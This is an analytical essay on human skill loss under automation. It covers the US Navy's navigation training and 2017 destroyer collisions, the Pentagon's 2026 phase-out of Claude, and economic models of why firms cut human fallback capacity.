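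The Academy brought the subject back in 2015, on orders from the head of the Navy. Press reports emphasised the risk of hacking, and students also took classes on cyber attacks and jamming. Arneson thought ordinary failures, such as a power loss or a faulty satellite, were more likely. Warships may also have to navigate with their radar switched off to avoid detection.

The Naval Academy's new instruction in celestial navigation lasted three hours, as part of a broader navigation course. Students attended slide presentations, did homework and took tests on the theory. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reported that they would not become skilled with a sextant, and that one instructor called the instruction "baby-stepping". Nearly 600 students a year also saw celestial navigation in use on summer cruises. By comparison, the Coast Guard Academy had once taught coastal and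 celestial navigation in semester-long courses, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation*.

Three hours of instruction is enough to learn that celestial navigation exists and roughly why it works, but an officer with no other training could not be expected to navigate a ship home with it. A ship needs only one or two people who can, and the Navy had begun training them earlier. In 2011, after the cruiser Port Royal ran aground off Hawaii, the Navy set up a four-week course for ships' navigators, later extended to five. The course started with paper charts and included celestial navigation. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) reports that 45 percent of the senior enlisted navigation specialists who took this course did not complete it, partly because they struggled with basic chart plotting. Many had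 learned their trade on the job, so this looks like never-skilling.

### Jamming since 2015

GPS signals are very faint by the time they reach a ship, so a fairly small transmitter on the same frequency can jam them by drowning them out. A crew usually notices jamming because the position disappears. In spoofing, a transmitter imitates the satellites and the receiver shows a false position, possibly without any alarm. A crew that has stopped checking GPS positions may not notice the error until the ship is in trouble.

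Jamming and spoofing have become much more common since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and merchant ships have encountered them repeatedly in the Black Sea, the Baltic and the Persian Gulf. Warships are better protected because they can use encrypted signals, which are harder to imitate, and carry inertial systems, which calculate the ship's position from its own movements but drift over time. A star sighting could correct that drift in mid-ocean, but much of the interference happens near coasts, where an error of a mile or two could put a ship aground. Crews there need to be able to fix their position by radar and bearings on landmarks, so present-day jamming is a stronger reason to practise those skills than to learn the sextant.

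### Compact disks instead of a classroom

From 1975, new officers in the surface fleet took a sixteen-week course before they joined a ship. In 2003 the Navy ended the course and sent new officers straight to sea with the curriculum on compact disks, known as "SWOS in a Box" after the Surface Warfare Officers School. They were supposed to study the disks between their other duties. After about a year they went ashore for three weeks, mostly to practise ship handling in a simulator.

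The change saved about $50 million a year, according to *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO had found in 2010 that the Navy had no measure of how the change affected officers' performance, so the Navy could not weigh the savings against any decline.

By 2008 the Navy had recognised that the disks were inadequate and added a three-week introductory course. It replaced this with an eight-week course in 2012, and in 2014 it added a second course for officers going on to their next ship. New officers had therefore been getting classroom training again for several years when the collisions happened in 2017. The disks may have done more harm to the training of the officers who taught them on board. New officers still learned most of their ship handling at sea, and the Navy's reviewers found that the quality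 of this teaching depended heavily on what the ship's other officers knew. Many of the mid-ranking officers of 2017 would have started with the disks, but most commanding officers would have started before 2003, since it takes about sixteen years to reach command.

### The Fitzgerald and the McCain

On the night of 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald was crossing a crowded sea lane off Japan. Its officers failed to tell apart two ships that were close together, and did not work out how near the approaching traffic would pass. A ship that stays in the same direction while its distance shrinks is on a collision course, but nobody on the Fitzgerald properly checked the container ship ACX Crystal for this. When the officer in charge of the bridge finally ordered a turn, the officer who should have passed on the order froze, and the ship began to respond only about thirty seconds before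 the collision, which killed seven sailors.

Two months later, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC before dawn in the Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed from a touch-screen console. The commanding officer saw that he was struggling and ordered a second sailor to take over speed control at another station. During the change, someone transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found that he could not steer and announced that the steering had failed, although it was working from the other station.

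The change had also unlinked the controls for the two propellers. When the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow, the second sailor slowed only the left propeller. The right one stayed at the setting for 20 knots, which made the ship turn faster to the left, into the tanker's path. Steering control moved between stations four times in the last two minutes. The collision killed ten sailors, injured 48 and caused over $100 million of damage to the destroyer, which did not return to operations until June 2020, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain Collision*.

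PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reproduces the National Transportation Safety Board's 27 findings. The board concluded that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. The written procedures on the bridge didn't explain how to transfer control between stations. An emergency button would have restored the steering and probably prevented the collision, but nobody pressed it in time.

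### How much was automation?

The investigators found four main problems, and they overlap.

The Navy admitted in *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) that nobody on the McCain's bridge, including the commanding officer, had been properly trained to use the console when steering seemed to fail. Three important members of the bridge team were on loan from the cruiser Antietam and had qualified without training on the differences between the two ships. The Fitzgerald's crew lacked much older skills, such as keeping a lookout and tracking other ships.

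The McCain's crew were acutely tired, especially the sailor who took over the speed control. The Fitzgerald's crew had reported for duty at six in the morning and worked a full day before the night watch began.

Commanders wanted more ships in the western Pacific than the fleet in Japan could supply while keeping up adequate training and maintenance. They cancelled 84 training events because of operational demands. The demand for ships contributed to the fatigue and inadequate training, and it helps explain why the McCain had borrowed sailors.

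Most sailors the Navy's reviewers interviewed considered the touch-screen throttle unusable and operated it with a trackball and buttons instead. An earlier version of the integrated bridge had worse faults. Crews on eight of the first twelve ships to receive it reported intermittently losing control of the throttles when they changed speed quickly.

Only the last problem comes directly from the new technology. The Fitzgerald would probably have collided whatever console it had. Simple, separate controls would have made the McCain's crew much less likely to lose track of the steering. The crew hadn't forgotten how to steer, but they had never properly learned the new system and, like the pilots of Air France 447, misunderstood what their controls were doing.

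The McCain was using a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by accident, so more manual operation would not have helped. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) therefore recommended that destroyers like it use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency.

Automation also had an indirect effect, by making smaller crews look feasible. The Navy wanted to save on staff, so from 2001 it cut the number of sailors on its ships and added automated bridge equipment to help smaller teams cope. One design assumed a bridge team of three. The Navy later put some of the sailors back, but did not give ships clear guidance on how a larger team should use equipment designed for a smaller one. The pressure came from budgets and operational demand, not from a rival navy that had automated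 sooner.

The Navy attributed the McCain collision primarily to complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures on board, but the NTSB gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had left the ship with poor training and procedures. The NTSB's explanation fits the evidence better, because all four ships that had serious accidents in the region in 2017 had passed the Navy's navigation certification.

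### The cost of rebuilding

After the collisions, the Navy planned to triple the hours of ship-handling training that officers receive in their first few years. The table shows the hours GAO reported in 2019.

| Course | Before the collisions | Mid-2019 | Planned for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic course, before the first ship (9 weeks) | 113 | 126 | 126 |
| New ship-handling course, before the first ship (4 weeks, later 6) | – | 158 | 241 |
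| Second ship-handling course, after the first ship (3 weeks) | – | – | 102 |
| Advanced course, before the second ship (5 weeks) | 61 | 77 | 66 |
| Total hours | 174 | 361 | 535 |

The Navy expected to spend $467.5 million on the new training programme through 2025, including two simulator centres. If the full saving from the disks lasted until the eight-week course opened in 2012, it came to about $450 million. The comparison is rough, because the Navy restored some training before 2012 and the new programme is meant to do more than replace the old course. Even so, the saving looks small once the costs include the damage to the ships. Seventeen people also died, though it is uncertain how much the disks contributed to their deaths.

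In early 2018, the Navy also had inspectors from outside each officer's chain of command assess 164 officers who had recently qualified to take charge of a bridge. The inspectors found significant problems with 18 percent and had some concerns about another 66 percent. A further 38 officers assessed by July 2019 did no better, but they had taken the basic course before the Navy changed it, so their results are weak evidence of how well the reforms worked.

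These results also cannot show how much damage the disks did, because the Navy had no comparable test from before 2003. Merchant officers also have weaknesses, although international rules require them to demonstrate their skills before promotion. A maritime training institute assessed more than 1,600 merchant mariners and found that 35 percent could not tune their radar properly and that many relied too heavily on electronic charts. The assessment is better evidence than either collision that automation weakens the habit of checking by other means.

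The most encouraging result came from a trial of the new ship-handling course, in which eighteen students with no experience at sea did better in some cases than qualified officers with more than a year on board. The group was very small, and the test may have resembled what the students had just practised. But time on board doesn't always give officers much practice at sea. Some told GAO that they had qualified without ever standing watch at sea, and others had spent much of their time on ships under repair.

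GAO criticised the Navy for planning to stop the independent tests after 2021, about three years before the first graduates of the full course would finish their first tour at sea. The Navy agreed to GAO's recommendation to keep testing. According to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), the Navy made only minor changes to officers' careers, and most officers thought specialised careers would prepare them better than the existing generalist one. Senior officials told GAO in 2019 that it could take sixteen years or more to know whether the new training produced better commanding officers. The outcome of the reforms is therefore still uncertain in late 2026 and might not be known until about 2035 or later.

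### Where the teaching came from

Celestial navigation was fairly easy to bring back because others had kept teaching and using it. The US Merchant Marine Academy had continued to teach it and shared its curriculum with the Naval Academy. The Coast Guard Academy, which had dropped it in 2005, restored it after three years. There was a current textbook, and the Naval Academy's sailing team used celestial navigation in a race to Bermuda. By 2015, an officer who had learned it in the mid-1990s would have served about twenty years, the point at which many officers retire. The Navy could still have found instructors in its own ranks, but after another ten years it would have had very few.

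The Navy also still had a school that could teach ship handling, in Newport, Rhode Island. The school had kept training more senior officers during the years when junior officers learned from disks, so it had teachers and a curriculum. It had acquired ship-handling simulators in 2003, and the Navy modelled its new programme on an existing one for a class of smaller ships, whose officers trained mainly ashore.

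The McCain's console was new and differed from the equipment on other destroyers, so neither older officers nor other services could teach sailors to use it. Unlike sextants, which work the same way on every ship, bridge equipment could differ even between destroyers of the same class. When the Navy's submarine force installed certain new systems, it cancelled the operators' qualifications and made them requalify. The surface fleet had no equivalent rule when it installed the McCain's console.

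## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The sailors on the McCain struggled with a console that the Navy had installed without training them properly. In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, the Pentagon caused the opposite problem by ordering its staff to stop using Claude, an AI model that many of them had come to rely on. The order is a rare chance to see what an armed force does when it loses an AI system that it is using in a war, though nobody intended it as a test of fallback capacity.

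Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of military systems.

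### Seven months

Most of these dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later appeals court ruling.

- **Late 2024.** Anthropic becomes the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified networks.
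- **July 2025.** The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- **27 February 2026.** President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation.
- **3 March.** Hegseth makes the designation formal. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days at most, which meant by 2 September.
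- **27 August.** A federal judge in California strikes down one designation.
- **25 September.** An appeals court in Washington upholds another by two votes to one.
- **Early October.** The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools.

The courts could reach different results because Hegseth had used two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently. The California judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access Claude once it is running in a national security system, so the company could not switch it off remotely. The appeals court replied that Anthropic still shapes how each new version behaves, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November,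 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, so the phase-out went ahead throughout.

### Back to Excel

In March, the Air Force Times carried a Reuters report based on interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors. Some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were doing it by hand again, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Programmers were losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had been widely used. Developers would also lose the agents they had built to sift through data.

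Many people complied reluctantly. One official explained that "no one wants to end their career over this". Others delayed. Some were still building automated workflows with Claude and did not want to stop. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

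The hardest case was Maven, a software platform made by the defence company Palantir that helps armed forces analyse intelligence and choose targets. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, compares Claude in the military's classified systems to a chatbot that sits on top of existing software. Claude summarised information for people and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

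Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven's software because people had used Claude Code to build many of its prompts and workflows, and instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. A source close to Palantir nevertheless told the magazine that swapping one model for another was simple. The replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

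The whole change took about seven months. Saunders may have been thinking of replacing an entire system, while Palantir could put a new model into an already approved platform. Or the Pentagon may have hurried its reviews, in which case it met its timetable partly by accepting a greater risk of the new models making mistakes nobody had looked for.

### When did Claude leave Maven?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved from Claude to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a Spanish version of the BBC's October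 report, says the Pentagon has now had to switch Maven to other models, which makes the change sound more recent.

The BBC may have been describing a move that finished in the summer. But Michael's timeline leaves little time for the change, because the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael also had a reason to make the change sound easy, since he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memorandum that justified excluding it.

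Michael's 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and the last 10 percent may well have been the most difficult. Even by his figures, the Pentagon had missed its own 180-day deadline by the time he spoke.

### What the phase-out tested

The Pentagon mostly replaced Claude with other companies' models. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the designation. The return to Excel is the main reported example of people taking work back from the AI, and the reports do not measure how much slower or less accurate the staff were. The episode is therefore much better evidence of how far the Pentagon depended on one supplier than of how much skill its staff had lost.

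Staff also never lost Claude without warning. It continued to support operations against Iran after the designation, and the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered several times to help with a handover. He said a priority was that troops not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

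A sudden failure would have been much harder to manage. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that on 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations off Anthropic's products. If Claude had stopped working that day, the staff who used it for those operations would probably have had no comparable model for at least several weeks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court's concern about this kind of failure, with AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic could not have shut Claude down remotely, but a cyber attack, a network failure or the discovery of a serious defect could have had the same effect.

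Even a sudden failure in 2026 would have revealed little skill decay. Military staff had been using Claude on classified networks for about sixteen months at most, and many for less. The Finnish accountants had relied on their software for seven years before their firm withdrew it. An intelligence analyst with ten years' experience in 2026 had done most of that work without a language model and could presumably do it again. By 2036, far fewer analysts might have that kind of experience.

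Staff did lose one skill at once, which was knowing where Claude tends to go wrong. People who had used it for months knew which requests it handled badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn expects the risk of automation bias to rise slightly after the switch, because people will be looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. People with the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn. They were in much the same position as the sailors on loan to the McCain, who were qualified on a different ship's controls.

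The phase-out also showed how much a model's usefulness depends on the tools around it. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took twenty minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed this mostly on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI on unclassified work, rather than on the replacement models. Users could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to their inboxes, and putting Claude back on the platform would not have changed that.

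### The mistake, according to Michael

Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its competitors and the military would have been stuck with it. He now wants several models in use at once. He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models had changed between the two statements, and neither man provided measurements.

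Michael is right about the main weakness. Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be operating on the classified networks. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, which was true of the market, but another vendor's model is a fallback only once it has been approved, is running on the right network and has users who know its faults.

Using several models does not remove all dependence. Maven belongs to Palantir whichever model runs inside it, and if a network fails, every model on it becomes unavailable. A similar dispute could also arise with another supplier. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. OpenAI accepted them at first, then added limits on surveillance after protests from the public and its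 own staff.

Having several models also does little to help an officer decide whether an answer is right, which is when the officer's own judgment matters most. If two models disagree, somebody must still choose between them, and if they agree, they may have made the same mistake because they were trained on similar material.

### Could AI hollow out military judgment?

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), fears that the US military could lose some of this judgment. Her August 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, examines how AI could affect military decisions and human judgment as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training.

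Young officers on a general's staff learn to recognise a bad plan through long, tedious hours of reading reports, comparing possible plans and working out whether there is enough fuel for each. If AI drafts the plans, a headquarters seems to need fewer officers, and those who remain get less practice. Twenty years later, some of these less practised officers will be generals. Catrinescu's model of a software firm that runs short of senior engineers works similarly, except that the firm could try to hire experienced people from elsewhere, while an army has to promote nearly all its generals from its own ranks.

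Research into deskilling, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, mostly concerns civilian work. It gives reason to look for the problem in the armed forces, but its findings transfer poorly to a military staff. An endoscopist does the same examination many times a week, and the clinic records the results. Most officers rarely or never plan a real battle, and when they do, nobody can say for certain how a different plan would have turned out. So a decline in judgment would be harder to notice in a headquarters than in a clinic, and nobody knows how good that judgment was before AI arrived.

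Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, by a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, relies on civilian evidence to argue that generative AI may erode critical thinking among national security staff. One study it cites suggests that people who let AI do their thinking on unimportant tasks may be out of practice when an important one comes along. This would be a particular problem for armed forces, which spend most of their time preparing for emergencies. But the essay also describes days of up to thirteen meetings, when the author often read the papers for a meeting while walking to it. An official that busy might well make better decisions with a good AI summary. The author accepts that some skills are safe to hand over and thinks working out which ones may be the hardest step.

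Christopher Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that AI is good at absorbing guidance and turning it into clear, plausible documents. But he warns that a plan that looks complete can hide the places where somebody still had to make a choice. A staff that asks for four objectives when it has the forces for two may get a well-written plan for all four. On this view, it does little harm if officers forget how to format a briefing, as long as they can still tell a commander to drop two of the objectives.

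Some commanders, by contrast, are pushing their teams to use AI. Another official who spoke to Vincent refuses to look at any product that the team has not put through AI at least once, because using AI is "a different skill" that people have to learn. This is a reasonable way to spread a new tool, but it also means that nobody on the team practises finishing a product without AI.

### The missing measurements

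Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to keep its AI users' skills sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat thought the hurry might explain this, and added that commanders in a long conflict always want more targets, faster. The article also describes an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on how language models can make people's reasoning more alike. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, worries that the models may discourage experienced analysts from following hunches that identify rare exceptions. His concern is closer to military work than a study of endoscopists is, but it is about what could happen to analysts, not their measured performance.

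Human judgment matters more here because there are few other checks on the AI. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon cannot independently verify what its AI suppliers deliver, although a recent memorandum ordered standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts.

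The US Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, but *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) calls its true effect on human thinking and decisions "unexplored". The Army War College's editorial *From the Editor in Chief* describes a 2026 project in which three panels of teachers examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on the college's final assessment of senior officers' strategic thinking. The results may help the Pentagon choose a model, but they cannot show whether an officer who uses one thinks better or worse. No published study seems to have measured how well military staff work without AI after getting used to it.

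AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports an experiment in which nurses rated how worried they were about intensive-care patients, either unaided or with an AI's predictions, its notes on the patient's data, or both. When the predictions were most accurate, the nurses did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI. They did much worse when the predictions were misleading. An experiment like this shows how people perform with good and bad advice, but researchers would have to follow the same people over time to learn whether they lose skill.

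A military version could use existing exercises. Several staffs, some with AI and some without, would plan against an enemy whose true position only the umpires knew, then swap conditions for a second scenario. The umpires would plant a few false reports and count the real targets each staff found, the wrong ones it listed and the false reports it caught. A year later, the same officers would do a new scenario without AI, alongside officers who had not used it in the meantime. The hard part would be finding enough staffs, because one good or bad commander can change a whole staff's result.

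The phase-out offered an easier way to start measuring how well military staff could still do the work themselves. For several months in 2026, some offices had given up Claude while others doing similar work were delaying. The Pentagon could have given both groups the same old intelligence questions, whose answers were known, and asked them to work without any AI. The comparison would have been rough, since the offices that delayed had probably relied on Claude more heavily, but it would have produced at least one number.

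## Why one firm or army finds it hard to hold back

Testing staff without AI takes them away from their work, which is harder to allow when an organisation is busy, as the Pentagon was with a war in 2026. Most organisations have some similar reason not to test. Keeping people in practice also costs money every month, and a firm that pays for it may be competing with firms that don't. Competition sometimes does make it impossible for one firm or army to hold back alone, as many people conclude, but the word covers several different pressures, some of which would exist even without competitors.

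### Who pays, and when

A firm that cuts its human reserve saves money from the next payroll, while the loss comes only when the AI fails, perhaps years later. Rohde (2026) calls this building up "capability debt" in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, which compiles other people's evidence and does not measure the effect. Wages are among the most visible costs in a company's accounts, but the accounts don't show what its staff could still do without the AI. If a serious outage happens in one year out of ten on average, a manager who cuts the reserve and changes jobs after three years has a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of leaving before one happens. The same incentive exists in an organisation with no rivals. The US Navy, for example, replaced its classroom course with compact disks mainly to save money.

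Firms that train people also risk losing them. Suppose a software firm spends €60,000 on training a junior engineer, who then produces €20,000 a year more than she earns. The firm recovers its money if she stays for three years. But a rival that trains nobody can offer her €15,000 a year more. If her employer matches the offer, it gains only €5,000 a year and needs twelve years to recover the cost.

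The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that because rivals can poach trained workers, trainees pay for widely useful skills themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. Juniors have also offset the cost of their training by doing routine work that the firm needed anyway. If AI now does that work more cheaply, training a junior costs the firm more than it used to, and the firm loses more when a rival poaches them. The problem is smaller for knowledge useful only inside one firm, such as how an online shop's old connection to its bank behaves, because no rival will pay extra for it. Some countries have also found ways around the problem. German employers take on hundreds of thousands of apprentices a year and teach them skills that other employers recognise.

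An AI failure also harms people outside the company that uses it. When a payroll company's AI goes down, the company loses some fees and perhaps some clients, but its clients' employees may be unable to pay their rent. A company that weighs the cost of keeping staff who can take over against only its own losses will keep too few of them, even if it has no competitors.

In war, a force that is slower than its enemy may be destroyed before its better judgment can help. This pressure exists only when there is a rival, and later savings cannot make up for a defeat.

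### A game between two payroll firms

A simple game shows how these pressures combine in business. Two firms run payrolls with the same AI system, and each decides whether to keep reserve staff who could do the work by hand. The numbers are invented and are in millions of euros a year.

- Each firm earns 20 before the costs below.
- A reserve costs 3.
- A firm that cuts its reserve while its rival keeps one can lower its prices, and takes business worth 2 from the rival.
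- The AI has a 10 percent chance each year of a long outage. It costs a firm without a reserve 40, or 4 a year on average, and costs that firm's customers another 20. A firm with a reserve avoids both losses.

If both firms keep their reserves, each earns 17. If one firm cuts its reserve while its rival keeps its own, the firm that cuts earns 20 + 2 − 4 = 18 and the rival earns 20 − 2 − 3 = 15. If both cut, each earns 16. Cutting therefore earns a firm more whatever its rival does (18 against 17, or 16 against 15), yet when both cut, each earns less than if neither had. Economists call cutting a dominant strategy in this case, and the game a prisoner's dilemma.

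Cutting is the dominant choice whenever the cost of the reserve plus the business at stake exceeds the firm's own average outage loss. Here that is 3 + 2 = 5, against 4. Changing a single number can reverse it:

| | If the rival keeps: keep / cut | If the rival cuts: keep / cut |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 17 / **18** | 15 / **16** |
| The firm must also pay for its customers' losses | **17** / 16 | **15** / 14 |
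| The chance of an outage is 15 percent | **17** / 16 | **15** / 14 |
| Customers pay 2 more a year for a proven reserve | **19** / 18 | **17** / 16 |

Keeping the reserve is now the dominant choice in every row but the top one. A cheaper reserve would work too. If a second vendor's model cost 1 a year and could take over in an outage, both firms would keep it. But that model would replace their staff as the backup, and the staff would still forget how to run a payroll.

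If more reliable AI lowers the chance of an outage to 6 percent, a firm's own average loss falls to 2.4, which is less than the 3 its reserve costs. Both firms then earn more if both cut their reserves, so competition no longer pushes them into a choice that leaves both worse off. But customers lose another 1.2 on average for each firm, which brings the total loss to 3.6, more than the reserve costs. The firms and their customers together would therefore be better off with the reserves, but the two firms would get rid of them even if they merged. Making firms pay for their customers' losses would help, but an agreement between the rivals would not.

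The game probably exaggerates the trap, because real firms compete year after year. With the original numbers, a firm that cuts first gains 1 for a year, then loses 1 every year once its rival cuts too. Two patient firms might therefore both keep their reserves without a rule requiring it. But each would have to see the other's reserves, which may be hard, since the Finnish accounting firm did not know the state of its own.

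### The AI Layoff Trap

The economics paper *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) develops a much fuller game of this type for layoffs. It starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages, but they then have less to spend, and other firms lose most of the resulting sales.

In the basic version, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's products, and owners spend nothing on them. Laid-off workers recover only part of their lost income. Automating one more task saves a firm s in labour costs and costs the industry ℓ in sales, but competition spreads the lost sales evenly, so the firm itself loses only ℓ ÷ N. Each further task is also harder to automate, at a rate set by k. A firm acting alone then automates

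(s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

of its tasks, while the firms would earn most together if each automated

(s − ℓ) ÷ k.

In an example using Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values, a worker costs 1 and AI costs 0.3 for the same task, so s is 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30 percent of lost wages, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. With seven firms and k = 1, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although 35 percent would be best for all of them. Their profits are still slightly higher than with no automation, but they get only about a quarter of the possible gain. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

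Understanding the problem doesn't help the firms avoid it, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Better AI can even widen the gap. If AI also produces more per task, each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, but none gains any when they all do it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then test six remedies against this one problem:

| Remedy | Does it correct the excess automation? |
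|---|---|
| Retraining laid-off workers | Partly, by restoring some of their spending |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Partly |
| Universal basic income | No, because a firm saves just as much by automating |
| A tax on profits | No, for the same reason |
| Agreements between firms or with workers | No, because firms gain by breaking them and workers' deals leave out rival firms |
| A tax on each automated task | Yes |

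In the example, the tax would have to be 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30 per task, which is the loss each firm imposes on the other six.

The most extreme version of the result, in which every firm automates everything and all would earn more if none did, needs stronger assumptions. Automating must be equally easy for every task, and each replaced worker must cost the industry more in sales than the firm saves. The second assumption is less likely to hold as AI gets cheaper, and it fails in the example above, where AI saves 0.7 and costs only 0.35 in sales. Workers are also unlikely to spend half their income on their own industry's products, unless the "industry" is most of the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that job losses have not yet reached the scale their model needs, and present the trap as a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

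More importantly for fallback capacity, the model is about lost customers. It leaves out expertise, forgotten skills and AI breakdowns, so it supports the claim about lost skills only by analogy. Firms in an industry do share a pool of experienced people, much as they share a pool of customers, and a firm that stops training juniors bears only part of the eventual shortage. But a laid-off worker stops spending at once, whereas a laid-off expert is at first available for rivals to hire. For a few years, one firm's cuts may make it easier for the others to keep a reserve of experts. The shortage comes later, when those experts retire and nobody has trained replacements. A tax on each automated task would not necessarily prevent the loss of skills, since a firm could pay it and still let its remaining people get out of practice.

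### When people delegate because others do

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do model lost skill. They use three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- H is human capability, where 1 means full competence;
- K is the capability of the AI on the same scale, which stays fixed;
- D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to the AI.

Two equations give the change in H and D at each moment:

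change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD̄D(1 − D)

People learn only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number ε lets people who know nothing start learning, for instance with a teacher. The last term of the top equation is forgetting, which grows with delegation. In the bottom equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are or when others delegate. D̄ is the average delegation of everyone else, which equals D if people are all alike.

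Park and colleagues' baseline values are α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. Suppose people with H = 0.8 delegate a tenth of their work to an AI with K = 0.9. In one time step, they gain 0.05 × 0.81 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0073 in capability by learning and lose 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0024 by forgetting, so their capability rises at first. Delegation also rises, from 0.10 to 0.109. Half of the increase comes from the AI being better and half from others delegating. But more delegation leads to still more, and by step 20 people delegate almost 90 percent of their work. By step 50 their capability has fallen to about 0.3.

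Pressure from other people strongly affects how much someone delegates. With γ and δ equal, delegation grows whenever K + D is greater than H. Someone with H = 0.95, who is better than the AI, will still delegate more and more once others delegate over 5 percent of their work. A firm that automates only because its rivals have is in a similar position, though Park and colleagues describe the pressure as social and their model contains no prices or profits.

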